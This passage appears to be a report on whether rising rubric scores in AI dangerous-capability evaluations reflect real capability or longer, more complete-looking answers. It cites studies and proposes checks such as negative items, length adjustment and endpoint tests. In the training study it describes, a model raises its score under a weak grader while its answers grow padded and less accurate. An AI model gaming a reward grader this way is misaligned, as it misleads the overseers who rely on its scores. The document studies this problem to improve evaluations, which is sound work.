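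The overlap has to include models that score below the old test's ceiling. If all four models had scored about 0.90 on the old test, developers could learn almost nothing from the results about how the two scales relate. They therefore need to build the harder test before scores on the old one reach the ceiling, or run the harder test on older, weaker models.

Anthropic's September 2026 update to VCT lowered Opus 5's score by 0.04 and raised Mythos 5's by 0.03. The average change is close to zero, but its standard error is about 0.035 because the overlap is only two models. If other models varied as much, Anthropic would need an overlap of about 25 models to get the error down to 0.01.

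The converted cutoff of 0.42 is also no better justified than the original 0.80. It marks the same level of performance only if both tests measure the same ability, but harder tasks often involve different skills or a different capability threshold. A developer should use the converted cutoff temporarily, then set a new one based on specialists' judgements of answers to the new tasks.

Anthropic's RNA design task originally measured how well a model ranks all the sequences, and on that measure Opus 4.8 (0.786) and Mythos Preview (0.768) scored about the same. On a newer measure that counts only the top 5% of sequences, Mythos Preview scored 0.214 and Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, which is no better than random ordering. The newer measure is more relevant to finding the best design, but there are no human scores for it yet, and Anthropic's formal benchmarks still depend on the original measure.

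## Whether a rising score means more capability or more complete-looking answers

A rising score is ambiguous even when the grader is accurate, noise is low and scores are well below the ceiling. Most checklist items give credit for including particular content, so a later checkpoint can score higher because it is more capable or because its answers are longer.

### How longer answers collect more items

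All five items on the dye checklist test whether the plan includes something. If a model can't identify the right wavelength, it can list three possible ones, and a lenient grader may tick the item even though the technician still won't know which to use.

Suppose a model's knowledge stays the same during training but its plans get longer. Each paragraph has a 5% chance of meeting any given item and a 3% chance of containing an error that ruins the plan. With $m$ paragraphs, the expected fractional score is $1-0.95^m$, and the chance of a plan with no ruinous error is $0.97^m$:

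| Paragraphs | Fractional score | Plans with no ruinous error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.64 | 54% |
| 30 | 0.79 | 40% |
| 40 | 0.87 | 30% |

The score would pass 0.80 at 32 paragraphs, when only 38% of the plans would work. Each paragraph would be as reliable as before, but a longer plan has more paragraphs that could be wrong.

An answer can grow longer without padding, because a model that has learned more has more to write down. A beginner may also need steps spelled out that an expert would take for granted. CB-1 concerns people with basic training, so some of that extra detail is part of the dangerous capability.

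### Experienced doctors and checklists

Medical examiners ran into the opposite problem decades ago, when skilled people scored badly on checklists. *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors on an OSCE, a clinical exam with actors as patients. Each participant interviewed two actors for 15 minutes, while an examiner filled in a yes-or-no checklist and gave an overall rating. The experienced doctors scored significantly lower than both other groups on the checklist and significantly higher on the overall rating.

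A likely reason is that experienced doctors skip questions once early answers have made them unnecessary. But the study doesn't show that the experienced doctors reached better diagnoses. Participants gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

A model's checklist score could therefore fall as its skill grows. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos 5's low virology score to the model writing shorter answers and skipping small sub-steps, which fits this pattern.

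### Training a model on the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI provide the clearest evidence of rubric scores rising while answers get worse. They tracked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through training that used the rubric score as the reward. A grader marked the model's answers against checklists, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In both medicine and science, they did one main run with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B), for four in total.

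Every 25 training steps, the team tested the model on the same 300 questions in each subject and had three stronger models grade the answers too. They then looked at the items that the training grader credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one, and measured how many of these the three reference models all rejected. If $w_i$ is an item's weight, $N_i$ is 1 for a newly credited item, and $J_i$ is 1 when all three reference models reject it, this share is

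$$E = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

| Training run | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine with the weak grader. Their shares also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

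The 65% counts only the items gained since the previous checkpoint, so it doesn't mean that most of the final score was undeserved. As real gains run out, mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new items. In the same run, the reference panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's score was highest at or near the end. A developer who relied on the weak grader would have thought the model was still improving after its answers had started to get slightly worse.

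With the strong grader, undeserved credit stayed fairly low, but the checklist still rewarded the wrong things. The three reference models compared medical answers from the trained model with answers from the original. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

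| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Items that reward the presence of content carried 90.2% of the rubric weight, while items that check for correctness or for the absence of something undesirable carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, had the largest gain of any kind of item, at 35 percentage points.

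Much as in the paragraph example, when answers to the same question met more presence items, they also tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed.

For dangerous-capability testing, the 78.4% figure probably overstates the decline, because judges working without a rubric were told to mark down padding, and padding doesn't make a working plan less dangerous. The 0.85-point drop in factual correctness is more relevant. On the judges' scale, it is roughly one more false claim per answer, which could be enough to ruin a laboratory plan. However, the judges were language models, and the team trained only one model for each condition.

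Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the end of real progress without a second grader. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sample ten answers to each question, and calculate how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

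The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. Within each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. But this method can't detect a bad rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

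### Checkpoints that never trained on the rubric

The Scale AI runs are close to a worst case, because no developer is known to train its models on the checklists it uses to test for dangerous capabilities. But a model can learn to write exhaustive answers from one set of checklists and then write the same kind of answers when it is graded on another.

Mahmoud and colleagues have some evidence of this from HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics that their model had not trained on. On a comparable scale, the medical model trained with the strong grader gained 0.065 on HealthBench and 0.135 on rubrics like those it had trained on. Its HealthBench answers grew to 1.7 times their original length, and their factual correctness fell by 0.42 points. Judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the HealthBench prompts where judging with and without the rubric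 both produced a clear winner. For the training rubrics, the figure was 82%.

The effect was weaker on unfamiliar rubrics but didn't disappear. HealthBench also puts more weight on avoiding mistakes (22.5% instead of 8.6%), so part of the difference may come from better rubrics.

Developers increasingly use checklists as training rewards in medicine, science and instruction following. A checkpoint may have learned from these checklists that thorough answers score higher, even if it has never seen a biosecurity rubric. Other parts of training can have the opposite effect, as the shorter answers from Mythos 5 suggest. Developers could at least publish the median answer length next to each checkpoint's score.

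Longer answers can also score higher because they are better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. All six combinations of model and effort level then graded all the answers. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the grader.

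The link between answer length and score largely disappeared when the two models were compared. Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.875, while Luna's averaged about 230 characters and scored 0.868. Luna's score also rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort with almost no change in length. Lin concludes that the graders rewarded answers for covering the criteria, not for length.

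Luna's improvement is good evidence that a score can rise without longer answers. The comparison between models is weaker, because Sonnet 5 wrote all the long answers. If its content was slightly worse and the extra length made up for it, the averages would look the same.

Lin's models hadn't trained on the exam rubrics, which makes the study closer to a developer's situation than the Scale AI runs. But the answers were far shorter than a laboratory plan, no human marked them, and most of the questions had official answers. On twelve of the questions, Lin removed parts of the grading guidance. The graders were about as reliable without the criteria as long as they had the official answers, but without either, their reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074. Lin didn't test graders that had criteria but no official answer, which is probably the usual situation when a task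 has many workable plans.

### Rubric scores and correct conclusions

A more direct test compares rubric scores with whether the model got the right result. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) does this with SpatialBench-Long, a set of 24 harmless research problems. Models analyse data on which genes are active in which parts of a tissue, and a program checks their conclusions against the accepted answers. Four language models also graded the records of 792 attempts against a rubric of key decisions, such as choosing the right comparison.

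Attempts that reached a correct conclusion averaged 72.2% on the rubric, and the others averaged 45.8%. A randomly chosen attempt from the first group would outscore one from the second about 79% of the time. Of all attempts, 5.9% reached a correct conclusion, compared with 34.2% of those in the top tenth by rubric score.

These figures support using rubric scores to rule out a capability more than to confirm one. The highest-scoring tenth of attempts contained more than half of the correct ones, and only about 3% of the remaining attempts were correct. But even in the top tenth, about two attempts in three ended with the wrong answer. In the middle of the scale, the success rate didn't rise steadily with the score, so a checkpoint's improvement from 0.50 to 0.60 might mean very little.

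The graders agreed closely (average correlation 0.93), but their combined score correlated only weakly with success (0.24). The second figure is low partly because so few attempts succeeded, but graders can still agree on a score that predicts success poorly.

The scores also depended on the model. With the same software, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 46.5% on the rubric and got 8 of 72 attempts right, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% and got 4 of 72 right. Those counts are too small to show that Gemini was better. But after Diks and colleagues adjusted for the task and the result, some models still scored up to 27 points below expectation and others up to 12 points above. If training changes a model's working style, its rubric score could change even if its success rate doesn't.

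A model can earn a high score with a wrong conclusion even if it didn't pad its answer. In a review of 75 attempts, the team found some where the model did most of the analysis correctly but chose the wrong final answer, and others where it gave only some of the accepted components. The program can also reject a valid conclusion that the test's designers didn't anticipate. In these cases, the rubric score included credit for real work that the pass-or-fail result didn't reflect.

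### Points and critical failures in the same trial

Graders in Anthropic's April 2026 virology trial recorded both rubric points and critical failures, which allows a similar comparison on a task closer to a capability threshold. The twelve biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 64% of the points, compared with 37% for the internet-only group, and avoided about 76% of the 18 possible critical failures.

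Critical failures fell from 6.6 per protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. This is some evidence of a real improvement, because if the model had only made the protocols look more complete, points should have risen without a fall in critical failures. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic doesn't list the 18 failures. If most of them are missing steps, a longer protocol would avoid more of them even if its author understood no more.

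The progress also fell well short of a working protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6. With no successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols on its own. Each had three to five critical failures, so the participants probably weren't the main obstacle.

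Mythos Preview scored 0.94 on the second of Anthropic's automated virology tasks. The two tests differ in content and grading, but someone who had seen only that score would probably have expected at least one complete protocol in the other test.

### Novices in the laboratory

Even if a protocol has no critical failures, someone must still be able to carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models. Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks, three of which formed the core procedure.

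In the language-model group, 5.2% of participants completed the core procedure, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. But when Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That group would have scored higher on a rubric with one item per step, even though its members were no more likely to complete the core procedure.

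The 21 steps aren't 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones. The result for the whole procedure is also very uncertain, since only nine people completed it. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12%, the trial would have needed about 350 people in each group to detect this reliably. One of the trial's authors writes for METR (2026) that the lack of a significant overall effect surprised many experts.

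The conversations suggest one reason why the extra progress didn't lead to more completed procedures. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but those requests were correct about as often. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts and concluded that incorrect advice and the novices' lack of hands-on skill were both part of the problem. They also found that a 2026 model gave more accurate advice.

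The trial compared people, not written plans, so it can't show how well a rubric score predicts success in the laboratory. But on a checklist item such as "specifies the materials", a wrong list would earn the same credit as a right one unless the grader also had to check that the materials were correct. If later models replace wrong lists with right ones, the score on that checklist could stay the same.

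### Checks to run at each checkpoint

A developer can test the two explanations by running a few extra checks whenever the score rises:

| Check | If the model became more capable | If its answers only became more complete |
|---|---|---|
| Negative items | fewer mistakes | as many mistakes, or more |
| Answers of equal length | most of the gain remains | most of the gain disappears |
| Earlier checkpoint told to be thorough | still scores lower | catches up |
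| Second, unseen rubric | similar gain | smaller gain, if it rewards correctness |
| Blind comparison by specialists | later plans seem likelier to work | no preference, or earlier plans seem better |
| Endpoint test | more successes | no change |

Negative items are easy to add because a grader can apply them to saved answers. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which describes a robotic system for biology experiments, uses one to penalize padding. Its 100-point assessment of written protocols deducts two points for each unrelated experimental procedure that an answer develops, but nothing for related extra material. This would catch irrelevant padding but not a wrong step that looks relevant.

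Specialists can turn common mistakes from earlier checkpoints into negative items. They should also include an open-ended item for any other error that would make the plan fail, since later checkpoints may make new mistakes. Developers should report the number of mistakes separately from the score, as in the military-planning test.

The simplest way to control for length is to ask both checkpoints for plans of, say, 1,500 words. For saved answers, the developer can estimate the effect of length from repeated attempts by the same checkpoint at the same task. If $\lambda$ is the rise in score for each doubling of length, and average length goes from $L_1$ to $L_2$, the adjusted gain is

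$$\Delta S_{\text{adj}} = \Delta S - \lambda \log_2\frac{L_2}{L_1}$$

Suppose the score rises by 0.08, length grows by a factor of 1.7, and each doubling of length adds 0.06 to the score. Adjusting for length leaves a gain of 0.034. This probably underestimates the real improvement, because longer attempts are often better in other ways, as Lin found within each question, and the adjustment would remove some of that improvement along with the effect of padding.

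Telling the earlier checkpoint to be thorough is another way to test whether a rising score reflects only more complete-looking answers. In the Scale AI study, the original model scored 0.25 on the medical rubrics, but 0.75 when it could see the rubric, more than it ever achieved through training. Many rubric items state the fact required for credit, so showing a model the rubric reveals answers, which an instruction to explain every step doesn't do.

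If that instruction is enough for the earlier checkpoint to catch up, the developer should check that checkpoint's answers for errors before dismissing the rise. If the answers are accurate, the earlier checkpoint already had the ability and the test underestimated it. The threshold crossing would then be real, but it would have happened earlier than the chart shows.

Different specialists should write the items for the second rubric without seeing the first set. The new rubric also needs to give more weight to correctness, because another list of things to include would reward the same padding. It stays useful only if nobody consults it when adjusting prompts or training.

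In a blind comparison, specialists read two plans for the same task, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which, and choose the one more likely to work. This is better than asking which plan they prefer, because a plan can be dangerous without being pleasant to read. If one checkpoint's plans truly win 80% of the time, about 20 pairs are usually enough to detect the difference. If the true rate is 60%, it takes nearly 200 pairs.

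Rubrics and specialists can agree well. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), three laboratory scientists ranked protocols from seven systems on 34 tasks without knowing which system wrote them. Their overall ranking had a correlation of 0.929 with the rubric's, which, with seven systems and no ties, means that two pairs of neighbours swapped places. However, telling different systems apart may be easier than comparing neighbouring checkpoints of one model, and nobody had to carry out the protocols for that ranking. The scientists may also have favoured complete-looking plans.

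An endpoint test is the most convincing check and often the hardest to build. A developer can't safely carry out a dangerous plan, but it can use harmless problems that demand similar skills and have a checkable result, as SpatialBench-Long does. Twenty tasks are enough to detect a large change. If the earlier checkpoint solves two of them and the later one solves eight, chance would produce an improvement at least that large only about 3% of the time. Detecting a small change would take far more tasks.

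The checks may disagree. If specialists prefer the later plans and mistakes become rarer, but endpoint successes don't increase, the model has probably made real progress without being able to finish the task. That should still worry a developer, because fixing one remaining weakness could turn many near misses into successes.

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to blame a threshold crossing on wordy answers. It should decide before testing which results would justify that explanation, and treat the crossing as real until it has those results.
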